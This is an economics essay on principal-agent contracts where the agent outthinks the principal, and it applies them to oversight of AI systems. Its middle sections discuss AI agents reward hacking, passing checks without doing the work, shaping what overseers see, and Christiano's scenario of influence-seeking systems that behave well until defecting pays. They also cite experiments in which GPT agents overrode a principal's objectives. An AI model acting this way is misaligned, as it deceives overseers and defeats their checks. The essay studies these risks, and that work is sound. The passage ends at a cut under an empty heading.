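# Contracts for a principal who is less capable than the agent

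## How contracts between a principal and an agent work

A principal-agent problem arises when a principal delegates a task to an agent who has his own aims and whose conduct she cannot fully observe. Landlords face it with tenants, shareholders with managers, and insurers with the people they insure. In contract theory, economists work out what terms the principal should set, given that the agent will respond to them in his own interest. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace the problem to conflicting objectives and private information, both of which must be present. An agent would need no incentives if he wanted exactly what the principal wants, or if she could watch him completely, since she could then write the required conduct into the contract and punish any departure from it.

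The agent's private information may be a fact, such as his true costs, or it may be what he does once he has the job, which economists call hidden action or moral hazard. Adam Smith recorded an early case in which French landowners complained that their sharecroppers used the landowners' cattle for carting instead of ploughing, because the sharecroppers kept all the profit from carting but had to split the profit from ploughing.

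Kenneth Arrow observed in 1968 that a principal picks an agent for his specialised knowledge, and so "can never hope to completely check the agent's performance". Agents therefore commonly know more than their principals, but economists have mostly not studied principals who also reason less well than their agents. This omission matters more now that people delegate work to AI systems. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, list "vast and dynamic action spaces" and shifting assumptions about rationality among the new problems that AI agents raise for the theory. This section starts with the ordinary model, in which the principal reasons perfectly but cannot fully observe what the agent does.

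### A model with two outcomes

A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties the agent's pay to something the principal can observe. The principal offers the contract, and the agent accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, he decides whether to do the work. A result then appears, and the principal pays what the rule prescribes for it.

Suppose doing the work costs the agent c, including the monetary value he places on his effort, and skipping it costs him nothing. The principal cannot see whether he did the work, only whether the job passes a check, such as an inspection or a test. Real work passes with probability p₁, and skipped work passes with the lower probability p₀. The principal values the work, and the check is only evidence of it. In Laffont and Martimort's model, by contrast, the observed result is output, which is also what the principal wants.

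The principal pays the agent a wage w for a pass and nothing for a fail. She would like to fine him for failing, but he has limited liability, which means his pay can't fall below a set minimum. Here the minimum is zero, perhaps because he has no savings to forfeit. Two conditions then have to hold.

The participation constraint is that taking the job and doing it must leave the agent at least as well off as declining. If declining is worth zero to him, this means

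p₁w − c ≥ 0.

The incentive constraint is that, having taken the job, he must do at least as well by working as by skipping the work and hoping to pass:

p₁w − c ≥ p₀w, which rearranges to w ≥ c/(p₁ − p₀).

The participation constraint alone would require a wage of only c/p₁. The incentive constraint requires more whenever skipped work has some chance of passing, so the lowest wage that gets the work done is c/(p₁ − p₀). The agent collects this wage with probability p₁, so his expected pay minus the cost of the work is p₀c/(p₁ − p₀). This is the agency rent, the amount he receives beyond the minimum needed to make the task worth doing. It equals p₀ times the wage, which is what he could expect to collect by doing nothing, so the principal has to leave him at least that much to get him to work.

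Suppose c = 6, p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.3, and the principal gains 50 if the agent does the work and nothing if the agent skips it. The wage for a pass is 6/(0.9 − 0.3) = 10. Expected pay is then 9, so the agent's rent is 3 and the principal's expected profit is 41. If she could see whether the agent did the work, she would pay 6 and keep 44.

Competition among agents would not eliminate the rent. An agent who offered to do the job for a wage of 8 would get 7.2 − 6 = 1.2 by working and 2.4 by skipping the work, so he would skip it. The principal in this model already has all the bargaining power but still has to leave the agent a rent, because a lower wage would not motivate the agent to work.

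Laffont and Martimort show that fines remove the agent's rent if he can afford to lose p₀c/(p₁ − p₀) for failing, which is 3 in the example. The principal then pays him 7 for a pass and fines him 3 for a fail. Her expected payment is 6.3 − 0.3 = 6, which equals the cost of the work, and the agent would earn nothing on average if he skipped the work. If he can afford to lose only 1, the rent falls only to 2.

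The rent is a cost to the principal but not in itself a waste. Di Tillio, in the textbook chapter *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, gives a case in which a wage floor raises a manager's expected pay from 625 to 700 euros and lowers the firm's profit by the same 75. Nothing is lost overall unless the firm has an alternative use for its money worth between 1,800 and 1,875 euros, in which case it drops a project that would have been worth doing. The same thing happens in the example above. Work that costs 6 to do now costs the principal 9 to buy, so jobs worth 7 or 8 to her go undone. (An agent who dislikes risk raises the bill for another reason, since he wants compensation for the gamble in his pay. That extra money only offsets his discomfort and leaves him no better off.)

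The principal has to pay much more if the check is worse at catching skipped work. If skipped work passed 60 per cent of the time, the wage would have to be 20 and the rent would be 12. At 80 per cent, the wage would have to be 60, expected pay would be 54, and the principal would do better to abandon the job.

### What the model takes for granted about the principal

The principal had to know c, p₁ and p₀ to set the wage at 10, and she had to know that working and skipping were the agent's only choices. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) sets out the canonical version, in which "all parameters are common knowledge". Small errors in these values can be expensive. If the true p₀ is 0.31, the agent expects 3.1 from skipping the work and 3 from doing it, so he skips it. The principal then loses 3.1 instead of making the profit of 41 she expected. Dütting and colleagues count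 this sensitivity among the main drawbacks of optimal contracts, and it is one argument for cruder schemes such as paying a fixed share of the results.

A cautious principal could pay 11 to leave room for error, but that margin does not protect her against an action she has overlooked. Suppose the agent can fake the job at a cost of 1, and the fake passes the check as often as real work does. Faking then leaves the agent 5 better off than working, whatever wage she offers. Hermalin and Katz proved in 1991, as Dütting and colleagues recount, that no contract can induce an action if another action, or a mixture of actions, costs the agent less and produces the same distribution of observable results. The principal would have to change the check, and she would need to know about the fake to do that.

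Economists also assume that the principal reads her evidence without bias and that reading it takes no time. On that assumption, Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that she should base pay on every signal that carries any information about the agent's effort. When there are many possible results and the agent cares only about his average pay, Laffont and Martimort find that she should reward only the result that is the strongest evidence of effort. They aptly compare her to an econometrician inferring a hidden quantity from data, which gives some idea of how well the theory requires her to judge evidence.

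Next, she can compute the best contract. Laffont and Martimort place no restrictions on the contracts she may write, which turns her task into "a simple optimization problem". In the procedure Dütting and colleagues describe, she solves a linear program (a standard type of optimisation that computers handle quickly) for each action the agent might take, to find the cheapest contract that would make him choose it. Then she picks the most profitable action. This is easy enough when there are few possible actions and results.

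Finally, the principal can enforce the deal. Laffont and Martimort assume a benevolent court that holds both sides to their word. They warn that this assumption is not harmless, even though nobody in the model ever ends up paying the court's penalties, since judges may need incentives too. The court has to bind the principal as well, because an agent who suspected that she would withhold the 10 after a pass would have no reason to work for it.

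### Missing information and bounded rationality

The principal in the example lacks information, because she does not know whether the agent worked. But she knows every possibility and its odds, and she draws the right conclusion from them. *Psychology and Economics* (DellaVigna, 2009) describes the standard economic actor as someone who uses the information available, "processing this information appropriately". A principal with bounded rationality processes information poorly, because she has too little attention, computing power or imagination, or because her judgement is biased.

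A homeowner who hires a roofer cannot tell from the ground whether he laid the waterproof membrane under the tiles. She is missing information, and she can deal with that by holding back part of his pay until the first heavy rain. Now suppose a surveyor tells her on page 40 of his report that there is no membrane. If she stops reading at page 5, doesn't understand the remark because she has never heard of a membrane, or likes the roofer too much to believe it, the problem is bounded rationality. A rough test is whether giving her the missing fact would solve the problem, which it would not in these cases because she already has the report.

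The line between missing information and limited reasoning is not perfectly sharp. In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) object that economists usually give the principal and the agent the same correct probabilities for everything uncertain, an assumption they call strong and often impractical. Their principal starts without any probabilities and learns from the record of past events. Even a flawless reasoner could be in that position, so this is still a case of missing information, but this principal knows less than one who is unsure only whether a roofer did a particular job.

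### Four kinds of capability

An agent can outclass his principal in several ways, and they enter the model at different points.

One way an agent can be more capable is by needing less effort for the same work, which lowers c in the formula. For example, an experienced translator finishes in an hour a document that would take a novice all day.

An agent can also be more capable than the principal by having more options. A teenager whose parents pay him to practise the piano behind a closed door has an extra option if he knows how to loop a recording. Georgiadis gives the example of Volkswagen. In 2008 its leaders planned a drastic increase in American sales and promised executives and engineers lucrative rewards for meeting the targets. Employees could have met them by building better cars, but cheating turned out to be much easier, and they masked the emissions of the company's diesel engines.

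Better knowledge and reasoning are a separate advantage, because they can help an agent who has no new options. A courier who knows the back streets can promise delivery within the hour, spend half of it on his own errands and still arrive on time. Camara and colleagues illustrate this with the tortoise and the hare. If both have an hour to cover a mile, the tortoise has to hurry, while the hare has time to rest or run in circles. A standard that makes a poorly informed agent work hard may therefore have little effect on a well-informed one. In the two-outcome model, a well-informed agent could tell on the day whether the inspector was likely to catch him, and would work only if so.

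The last kind of power is over what the principal sees and believes. For example, a builder who sends his client photographs of the site chooses where to point the camera. In the model Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) study in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, an outside party decides what evidence of the agent's action the principal will receive, and she then writes the best contract she can based on that evidence. They found that almost any division of the gains is possible, as long as the agent does at least as well as he would by walking away, and the principal does at least as well as she would by walking away or by paying a flat wage for the work that takes the least effort.

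In the running example a flat wage buys no work, so the principal's floor is zero. If the agent chooses the check, he does best with one that always passes real work and passes skipped work 88 per cent of the time. She would not hire him if the check were useless. The formula then gives a wage of 6/0.12 = 50. He does the work and keeps a rent of 44, and she is left with nothing, even though she knows exactly how poor the check is and responds to it as well as anyone could. An agent who could also mislead her about the 88 per cent could push her into a loss.

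An agent can gain some of the four kinds without the others. Whether a smarter agent costs the principal more is disputed, and the answer depends largely on which kinds the agent has gained.

### The usual direction of behavioural contract theory

Economists have studied contracts between parties who reason unequally well, but the weaker party is nearly always the agent. *Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014) reports that in almost all applications, researchers give the agent a psychological bias and keep the principal fully rational. This assumption partly reflects the subject matter. In what Kőszegi calls exploitative contracting, the principal is a firm and the agent is a consumer who overlooks a fee or misjudges how she will use the product, and the firm designs its terms around her mistake. The assumption suits this case because large firms write the contracts that consumers sign.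 It is probably also convenient, since an "optimal contract" is easiest to define when the person choosing it optimises.

When the principal is the less capable party, the one who makes mistakes also writes the terms. The agent reads them before deciding what to do, so he can look for her mistakes and choose an action that profits from them. The same mistakes may have led her to hire him, as with the principal who expected 41 and lost 3.1. A regulator can protect consumers by banning terms that exploit them, but here the principal wrote the harmful terms herself, believing they served her. She instead needs terms that still work tolerably well when she is wrong about the agent, or a way to find out that she is wrong.

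## Do smarter agents cost the principal more?

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson argued that agency theory gives people little reason to fear smarter agents. He was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described two ways handing work to AI systems could go wrong.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal, because it can search a huge number of strategies for whatever raises a score. A police force that aims to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them and hiding its own failures. Christiano also worries that training might produce systems that seek influence. They would perform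 well in training because doing so is a way to gain influence, and they would keep behaving well until they stood to gain more by stopping.

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, considered the claim that as agents became more capable, agency rents and failures would grow so fast that people ended up worse off overall. He thought it more plausible that when agents do twice as much, they also keep and waste about twice as much, which leaves the principal ahead. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who coordinate with each other, but Hanson knew of no finding that smarter agents are worse. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, "and thus infinitely smart", and still find modest rents. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing advisers to run the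 kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter advisers, and suspected the opposite. He put the burden of argument on anyone who thought AI was different.

The point about perfect rationality is correct, but it doesn't settle whether smarter agents cost the principal more. The agent in the two-outcome model already reasons perfectly about his only choice, which is whether to work, so making him smarter would change nothing. Economists can't learn the effect of greater intelligence from models that already assume it is unlimited.

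Christiano replied that economists also make the principal infinitely smart. He expected that if they allowed for limits on both the principal and the agent, they would find costs like those of hidden information, which they usually use to represent differences in ability. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as how hard the agent is trying, and he saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of it.

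They also disagreed about the child. Christiano thought the child would lose out once a neighbouring king had smarter advisers, because keeping up would mean handing more and more decisions to advisers at home. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, pointed to young rulers whose own protectors deposed them, such as Edward V of England, and argued that Hanson was relying on institutions strong enough to punish betrayal. A reader objected that a list of deposed children is a biased sample. Learning anything about the gap in ability would require knowing whether advisers depose children more often than adults, and nobody in the exchange had those figures.

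### The search for a weaker principal

Hanson had also said that economists have models with a boundedly rational principal and a perfectly rational agent, and that the added rents in these models are not huge. Such models would be much better evidence than the twelve-year-old. In a later thread, a commenter asked which models he meant, and Hanson replied with a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". The commenter, who had already looked through the five reviews cited in Hanson's post, asked again. Hanson then sent a narrower search and links to three works. The commenter answered that in all three, either only the agent had limits or both parties had the same limits.

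Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, was one of the three. Their agent is an employee who may not realise, for instance, that her employer could give her a poor retirement plan. They call the principal "omniscient" and explicitly leave out the case in which he is the unaware one, so their principal knows more than the agent, the reverse of what Hanson needed. Another link led to *Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships*, which reports a laboratory experiment on hidden action. Standard theory did not fit people's behaviour, and a model that allows for mistakes fit much better. This is evidence that real people don't reason as perfectly as the theory assumes, but it does not show what happens when the agent reasons better than the principal.

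Neither Hanson nor his critics produced the kind of model he had described, and the claim that a gap in intelligence leads to enormous rents had as little support as his view.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched extensively for models in which the principal's rationality is more limited than the agent's. They consulted several contract theorists and found two papers. In one of them, Zhao's *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (2008), either party may be unaware of some of the available actions and may be surprised after signing.

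A moderator of LessWrong, the forum where the review appeared, praised it but complained that it didn't explain how the search was done. This matters because a search that finds almost nothing may have missed relevant papers. A search for bounded rationality could miss models in which the principal is at a disadvantage only because she doesn't know what the agent can do, since economists treat that as missing information. Still, two papers is very few, and Hanson had spoken of a "large and robust" literature.

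Carlier and Davidson also argued that economists model very specific agency relationships, and that small changes in a model's assumptions can change its conclusions. They therefore saw no general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be. Hanson replied that thousands of critiques take this form, and that one could dismiss any theory in any field by pointing out that its assumptions are unproven and its conclusions depend on them. He also denied having called the literature strong evidence against high rents, saying his claim had been about who bears the burden of proof.

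Hanson is right that sensitivity to assumptions isn't enough reason to reject a theory, since little of economics would survive that test. But his reply doesn't answer a narrower objection. Economists have nearly always assumed that the agent can't outthink the principal, so their results, however reliable elsewhere, are no evidence about what happens when the agent can.

### Christiano's answer about rents

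Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required extremely high agency rents, and he said it did not. In his scenario, AI systems would collect ordinary rents and grow richer as a group. People would also be richer in absolute terms, unless a conflict followed, but they would lose relative influence. He compared their position to that of Americans as China rises, and he thought the loss of influence was bad in itself because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future".

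On this reading, the largest losses happen after the job is over. In Carlier and Davidson's example, an agent might spend his wages on a gun and shoot the principal, yet his rent would be no larger than if he had spent them on a holiday. They concluded that rents are too narrow a measure of what could go wrong, and that agency theory does not conflict with Christiano's scenario.

This makes the original dispute look partly like a misunderstanding, though Hanson was not entirely to blame. Christiano had written that measurable proxies "will come apart" from what people care about, and that people would be getting richer "for a while", which suggests that they later get poorer. Hanson maintained that the essay was plainly about agency failures, and that the fear of AI systems becoming relatively wealthy was an old one. Carlier and Davidson agreed that his reading was reasonable. His question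 is still worth answering, because the size of the rents affects how much influence AI agents could buy.

### Capability in the two-outcome model

In the running example, work costs the agent 6 and is worth 50 to the principal. Real work passes her check 90 per cent of the time, and skipped work passes 30 per cent. The table shows the wage, the agent's rent and the principal's profit after one or two changes to this example. In every row except the last, she knows about the change and, if any wage can get him to work, pays the lowest one that does.

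| What changes | Wage for a pass | Agent's rent | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | 41 |
| Work costs the agent 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 45.5 |
| Skipped work passes 80% of the time | 60 | 48 | −4 |
| Both of these | 30 | 24 | 23 |
| The agent can fake the work for 1, and the fake passes 80% of the time | 50 | 39 | 5 |
| The agent knows which days the inspector is lax | 7 | 2.1 | 28.7 |
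| Skipped work passes 80% of the time, but the principal believes 30% | 10 | 8 | −8 |

**Cheaper effort** helps the principal. Halving the cost of the work halves the wage she must offer and therefore the rent, because an agent who finds the job easy needs less of a reward to do it. This is the case that best fits Hanson's twelve-year-old. The child hires a steward who gets through the accounts in half the time, and both the kingdom's bill and the steward's rent go down. (She has to know that the work has become cheaper, though. If she kept paying 10, her profit would stay at 41 and the agent would keep the whole saving.)

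An agent who gets better at passing without working, by contrast, costs the principal more. If skipped work passes 80 per cent of the time, the rent is sixteen times as large and the principal can no longer afford to have the job done, even though the agent is no worse at the work than before.

When both changes happen together, the principal makes 23, which is better than not hiring anyone but little more than half of what she made with the less capable agent. Her expected payment is p₁c/(p₁ − p₀), so if p₁ stays the same, she gains only if the cost of the work falls by a larger proportion than the gap between the two pass rates. Here the gap has shrunk to a sixth of its former size, from 0.6 to 0.1, so the cost would also have to fall to a sixth, from 6 to 1, to restore her profit of 41. The agent's rent would then be 8 instead of 3, so a higher rent does not always mean that the principal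 is worse off.

**More options** for the agent can raise or lower the principal's profit. If he finds a way of doing the job that is worth 80 to her instead of 50, with the same cost and the same pass rates, her profit rises by 30. If he finds a way to fake the job at a cost of 1, she is left with a profit of 5. The cost of faking protects her a little, because she has to pay him only for the extra 5 that real work costs him. That protection disappears as he gets better at faking.

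**Better knowledge** can hurt the principal even though the agent's rent falls. Suppose the inspector is lax on 30 per cent of days and passes everything. On the other days he is strict, fails all skipped work and passes real work six times in seven. An agent who can't tell the days apart faces the original odds, a 90 per cent chance of passing if he works and 30 per cent if he doesn't. An agent who can tell them apart won't work on a lax day at any wage, but will work on a strict day for a wage of 7. The principal therefore gets the work only 70 per cent of the time. Her profit falls by 12.3, so the lower rent doesn't mean that her problem is milder.

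This case also bears on Hanson's doubt that smarter agents would have more of the harmful kind of information. The agent might work out what sort of day it is without being told, using the inspector's diary, the weather or the last few results, all of which the principal could also see.

**Power over what the principal sees and believes** can also raise the chance that skipped work passes, and can keep her from noticing the increase. In the last row she still offers 10. The agent expects 3 from working and 8 from skipping the work, so he skips it and she loses 8 on average. His rent is much smaller than the 48 he would get from a principal who understood the danger and insisted on having the work done. He can get a very large rent only if the principal understands the danger and still thinks the job is worth it.

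A principal who knows the odds would never accept the loss in the last row, since she can always decline to hire. A commenter on Hanson's post made this point about the standard theory in general. Delegating can't leave a rational principal worse off on average than keeping control, so economists who assume a rational principal have already ruled out Christiano's worst outcomes.

Hanson is therefore right about an agent who gets better only at the work, and Christiano's worry is justified if the agent improves faster at passing the check than at doing the work. The two skills will often improve together. A programmer who learns to write better code also learns more ways to write code that passes the tests without doing what the client wanted. The principal can respond by improving the check, which brings p₀ back down. Christiano expected people to manage this for a while, but doubted they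 could keep it up once the systems became too complex for human reasoning.

Carlier and Davidson suggested that competition might keep rents down, because AI systems are much easier to copy than skilled workers. In this model, copying alone would not help, because identical agents all need the same wage. The principal benefits only if she can choose among agents who differ and can tell which are harder to tempt.

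### Work since the dispute

Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson tried to observe the conflict directly in 2023, in work that appears in a comment under Hanson's post. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task, and agents based on either model overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more to who had what information, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier alignment training. These results don't support the idea that a more capable model must be a worse agent, but they come from one task and two models that are now far out of date.

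Some researchers have adopted the framework more readily than Carlier and Davidson did. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats agency theory and the common law of agency as robust tools for many of the problems AI agents raise. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have definitions for several forms of scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals. Neither argument depends on the size of the rents. One can accept that overseers and AI systems have a principal-agent problem without accepting that results about well-informed employers apply to it.

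*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) comes closer to the question of capability. It models an AI agent that divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which its evaluators score. The agent responds partly to the score and partly to what the principal wants, so it tends to neglect the unscored aspects. As the agent gets more tools, each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of the pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 19 things to check and 100 tools create at least 1,090. Evaluators who can make only one check per tool would cover at most 53 per cent of them in the first case and 9 per cent in the second.

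This is a good reason to expect that checking will fall behind as agents gain options. Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion grows without limit, but this does not follow from their model. Their agent cares about every unchecked aspect in proportion to how much the principal cares about it, so if the evaluators checked nothing, it would divide its effort exactly as the principal wished. Lower coverage can therefore make the distortion larger or smaller, depending on how strongly the agent shifts its effort towards what is still checked. They also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents would stop gaming the evaluation and start degrading it. In the terms used here, an agent with more options would become one with power over what the principal sees. Their formal analysis of where that threshold might lie is only partial.

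The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now has the gap that Hanson's questioner encountered on its research agenda. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, it suggests studying cases in which both the principal and the agent have limits but the principal's are much tighter. It points to computer science research on proof systems in which the party checking a proof has less computing power than the party supplying it. AISI also asks how researchers should define "more capable" when they study scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger AI system. It suggests that such oversight might be impossible under some definitions.

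The agenda also covers actions the principal doesn't know about. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that paying the agent a fixed share of the results can be the best contract in that situation. But he assumed that none of the unknown actions could do the principal severe harm, and AISI does not want to assume this about AI agents.

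## When the principal does not know what the agent can do

The principal who paid for a passed inspection lost her profit because she had overlooked one action, an easy way to fake the job. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asked what contract a principal should write if she knows that her list of the agent's actions may be incomplete. In his model, unlike in the inspection example, the principal observes output, the value she gets from the work.

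A landowner lets a tenant farm her land. She knows of at least one farming method he can use, what it costs him and what harvests it tends to produce. He may know other methods, but she doesn't know what they are or how likely he is to know them. Carroll therefore does not assign probabilities to what the tenant can do. The landowner judges each contract by its payoff guarantee, which is the least she can expect from it whatever other methods the tenant knows.

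An action in this model consists of a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over output. The agent knows his whole action set (everything he can do) and picks the action with the highest expected pay minus cost. Neither party minds risk. Output, pay and costs cannot be negative, and at least one known action produces more than it costs.

### The guarantee from a fixed share

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of output. In Carroll's example, the share is one-third, and the principal knows of an action that would earn the agent an average of 400 after his costs. The minimum expected payoff this guarantees her can be derived in three steps.

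1. Whatever else the agent can do, he can still take the known action, so he will only choose something that leaves him with at least 400.
2. His costs are never negative, so his expected pay before costs must also be at least 400.
3. She keeps two-thirds of output and he gets one-third, so she always receives twice what he is paid, which is at least 800.

More generally, if the agent's share is α and the best known action leaves him with V, she can count on V(1 − α)/α.

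The guarantee does not depend on how many unknown actions the agent has. He will take only one action, and it has to be worth at least 400 to him. Carroll shows that a single extra action is enough to produce the worst case, so adding more cannot lower the guarantee.

The guarantee also holds if a tenant learns to do the known work with less effort, which counts as a new action in this model. Learning to forecast the weather counts too, because working hard only in promising years is a plan with its own level of effort and its own distribution of harvests. An agent can therefore become more efficient, gain options and learn more without weakening the guarantee, provided he can still do the known work. The principal doesn't need to understand what he did. If he finds a method that takes no effort and yields 3,000, he collects 1,000 and she collects 2,000. Hanson guessed that agents who do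 twice as much also keep about twice as much, and under a linear contract this is exactly true of the agent's pay.

### Choosing the share

Suppose the principal knows of only one action, with expected output Y and cost c. It leaves the agent with αY − c, so her guarantee is

(1 − α)(αY − c)/α = Y + c − αY − c/α.

A larger share gives the agent more to lose by switching to something unproductive, but leaves less for the principal. Her guarantee is largest when α = √(c/Y), where it equals (√Y − √c)².

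Suppose the landowner knows of a method that yields 100 and costs the tenant 25. She guarantees herself the most by giving him half the yield. He can then earn 50 − 25 = 25 with that method, and she is guaranteed 25 as well. Giving him 30 per cent would guarantee her only about 12, and giving him 80 per cent about 14. Her worst case under the half share is that he has another method that costs him nothing and yields barely more than 50. He would choose it because half of that yield is slightly more than the 25 he would net from the known method.

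A guarantee of 25 is modest when the known method creates a surplus of 75. If that method always yielded exactly 100 and she knew his only alternative was to do nothing, she could pay him 25 for a harvest of 100 and keep the other 75. If he turns out to have no other methods, she gets 50 under the half share, so her caution costs her 25.

When the principal knows of several actions, she should base the agent's share on the one with the largest √Y − √c, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. An action that yields 64 at a cost of 4 has a surplus of only 60, but giving the agent a quarter of output guarantees her 36. *Robust Incentives for Effort*, a shorter account by Carroll, uses a known action that yields 90 at a cost of 10. The agent gets a third of output, which guarantees the principal 40, and by the formula no other share would guarantee her more.

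### Why no other fixed contract does better

Contracts with bonuses, thresholds or sliding scales can also provide guarantees. Carroll's main theorem is that none of them provides a better guarantee than the best linear contract, as long as the principal does not choose her contract at random.

Trying to improve on a particular contract illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the known method yields 80 or 120 with equal probability, still at a cost of 25, and the landowner offers a bonus of 50 for any harvest of 80 or more. The known method leaves the tenant with 25. But he might also have a free method that yields 80 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. He would prefer that method, which would leave her with about 15 on average.

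On a graph of pay against output, a straight line from zero through the point where a harvest of 80 earns 50 represents a linear contract with a share of 62.5 per cent. This contract never pays less than the bonus did, and it pays 75 for a harvest of 120, so the known method now leaves the tenant with 37.5. The principal's payoff is always 0.6 times the tenant's pay, which guarantees her 22.5. Lowering the share to one-half raises the guarantee to 25.

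Carroll does the same with any contract. He finds the combination of expected output and expected pay that is worst for the principal, then draws a straight line that touches the contract's upper edge there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The agent can secure at least as much under this line as under the original contract, and the relationship between his pay and her payoff that produced the original guarantee still holds. If the line pays a lump sum for zero output, the principal can remove that sum without changing what the agent chooses. The straight line helps because the principal knows only one thing about what will happen, the minimum the agent will earn, and a fixed ratio between his payoff and hers is the best way to turn that into a minimum for herself.

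The theorem still holds under several changes to the model. A linear contract is still best if the principal knows the least that any given expected output could cost, which addresses the objection that the original model allows enormous harvests at no cost. The same is true if she has to promise the agent some minimum expected payoff.

Carroll proves that the principal cannot guarantee herself more by offering a menu of contracts, designed for agents with different abilities, to get the agent to reveal what he can do. She could guarantee herself more if she could observe his action set and tailor the contract to it, but he chooses from a menu in his own interest.

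Limited liability matters here as well. A tenant with savings could pay her a rent of 75 in advance and keep the whole harvest. She would then have the full surplus for certain, and his secret methods would not affect what she received.

### Drawing the share at random

The principal can raise her guarantee by randomizing the share. Kambhampati (2022) proved in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that whenever the best linear contract has a share above zero, tossing a coin between that share and a slightly lower one guarantees her strictly more.

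Suppose the landowner tosses a coin to decide whether the tenant's share is one-half or two-fifths. On its own, the lower share would guarantee her only 22.5, because the tenant might have a free method that yields 37.5. But the tenant has the same methods available whichever way the coin lands. If he has a free method that yields 50, he uses it at either share, and she gets 25 or 30. If his only free method yields 37.5, he uses it at the lower share but goes back to the known work at the higher one, which leaves her 50. Because no single set of methods is the worst for both shares, the coin toss guarantees her 27.5, more than either share does alone.

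This result raised the possibility that the best random contract might not involve fixed shares at all. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found that it does. Any lottery over finitely many contracts can be matched or improved by making each contract in it linear and leaving the probabilities alone. With one known action, the highest share in the best lottery is the α* that maximises

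(αY − c)/(−ln(1 − α)),

and this maximum is also the guarantee. The probability of drawing a share below α is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*). For the landowner, α* is about 0.62 and the guarantee is about 38, compared with 25 from a fixed share. More than a quarter of the draws give the tenant over half the harvest, so randomising is not simply a way of paying him less.

The lottery's proportional advantage over a fixed share is larger when the known work is barely worth doing. If the work cost 81 instead of 25, the best fixed share would guarantee 1 and the best lottery about 4.7. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the ratio of the two guarantees grows without limit as the cost approaches the output. They also find that the principal doesn't need to commit to the lottery, because in the worst case every share she might draw leaves her equally well off. Adding menus to the lottery doesn't help.

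All of this assumes that the agent's options are settled before the draw. That is reasonable if they depend on the soil and the climate, but less so if the agent can invent new methods once he knows his share. In the worst case, a tenant offered one-half would then invent the free method that yields 50, and one offered two-fifths would invent the one that yields 37.5. The coin toss would guarantee only 23.75, less than the fixed share does. A more inventive agent is therefore a reason to trust the lottery less, though the fixed share's guarantee is unaffected.

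### Firms, uncertain results and unknown beliefs

The party on the other side of a contract is often an organisation, and the person who signs may not do the work. *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (Walton and Carroll, 2022) gives two conditions on how such a party behaves that are together sufficient for linear contracts to remain best. Under Richness, if the party might produce one pattern of output, it might also produce any other pattern with the same average output and at least as much average pay, so it may be able to exploit any nonlinearity in the contract. Under Responsiveness, if a new contract pays at least as much for everything the party might have done before, and no more for something it would not have done, the party doesn't switch to the latter.

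They applied these conditions to a principal who hires a supervisor, who in turn hires a worker. Linear contracts are best if the supervisor knows everything the worker can do, or if she may know more than the principal does but still plans for the worst case. Linear contracts can fail to be best if she knows only what the principal knows and also plans for the worst case.

A principal might instead know every action but be unsure what results each one leads to. Dütting and colleagues describe a version in which she knows what each action costs and how much it produces on average, but not how the results vary around that average. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) studies a similar case, in which she is unsure how effort affects the signal she pays for. Linear contracts give the best guarantee in both cases. The agent's expected pay under a linear contract depends only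 on the average, so she can predict what he will do without knowing how the results vary.

Carroll's model also assumes that the principal and the agent agree on how likely each result of an action is. *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) drops this assumption. The principal knows the agent's possible levels of effort and what each costs, but not what the agent believes about the results. In one example, both sides know that low, medium and high effort cost the agent 0, 8 and 20 and produce 40, 80 and 120 on average. The agent might think that medium effort produces 80 for certain, or that it produces either nothing or 160. Giving him 30 per cent of the output makes high effort worthwhile for him whichever he believes, and guarantees the principal an average of 84.

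The best contract is not always linear. If medium effort costs only 5, the share needed to ensure high effort rises to 37.5 per cent, and the principal is left with 75. She does better by giving the agent all output above 80 and none below it. Some agents will then choose medium effort and others high effort, but by her estimate she gets 80 either way. Rosenthal shows that linear contracts are best again when output can vary over a wide enough range, and that lotteries and menus then do not improve on them.

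This guarantee rests on different assumptions from Carroll's. Rosenthal's agent has no unknown actions and controls only how hard he works. Output can also be only a signal of something else the principal values. The result therefore protects her against an agent who sees the world differently than she does, but not against one who can take actions she doesn't know about.

### Losses below zero

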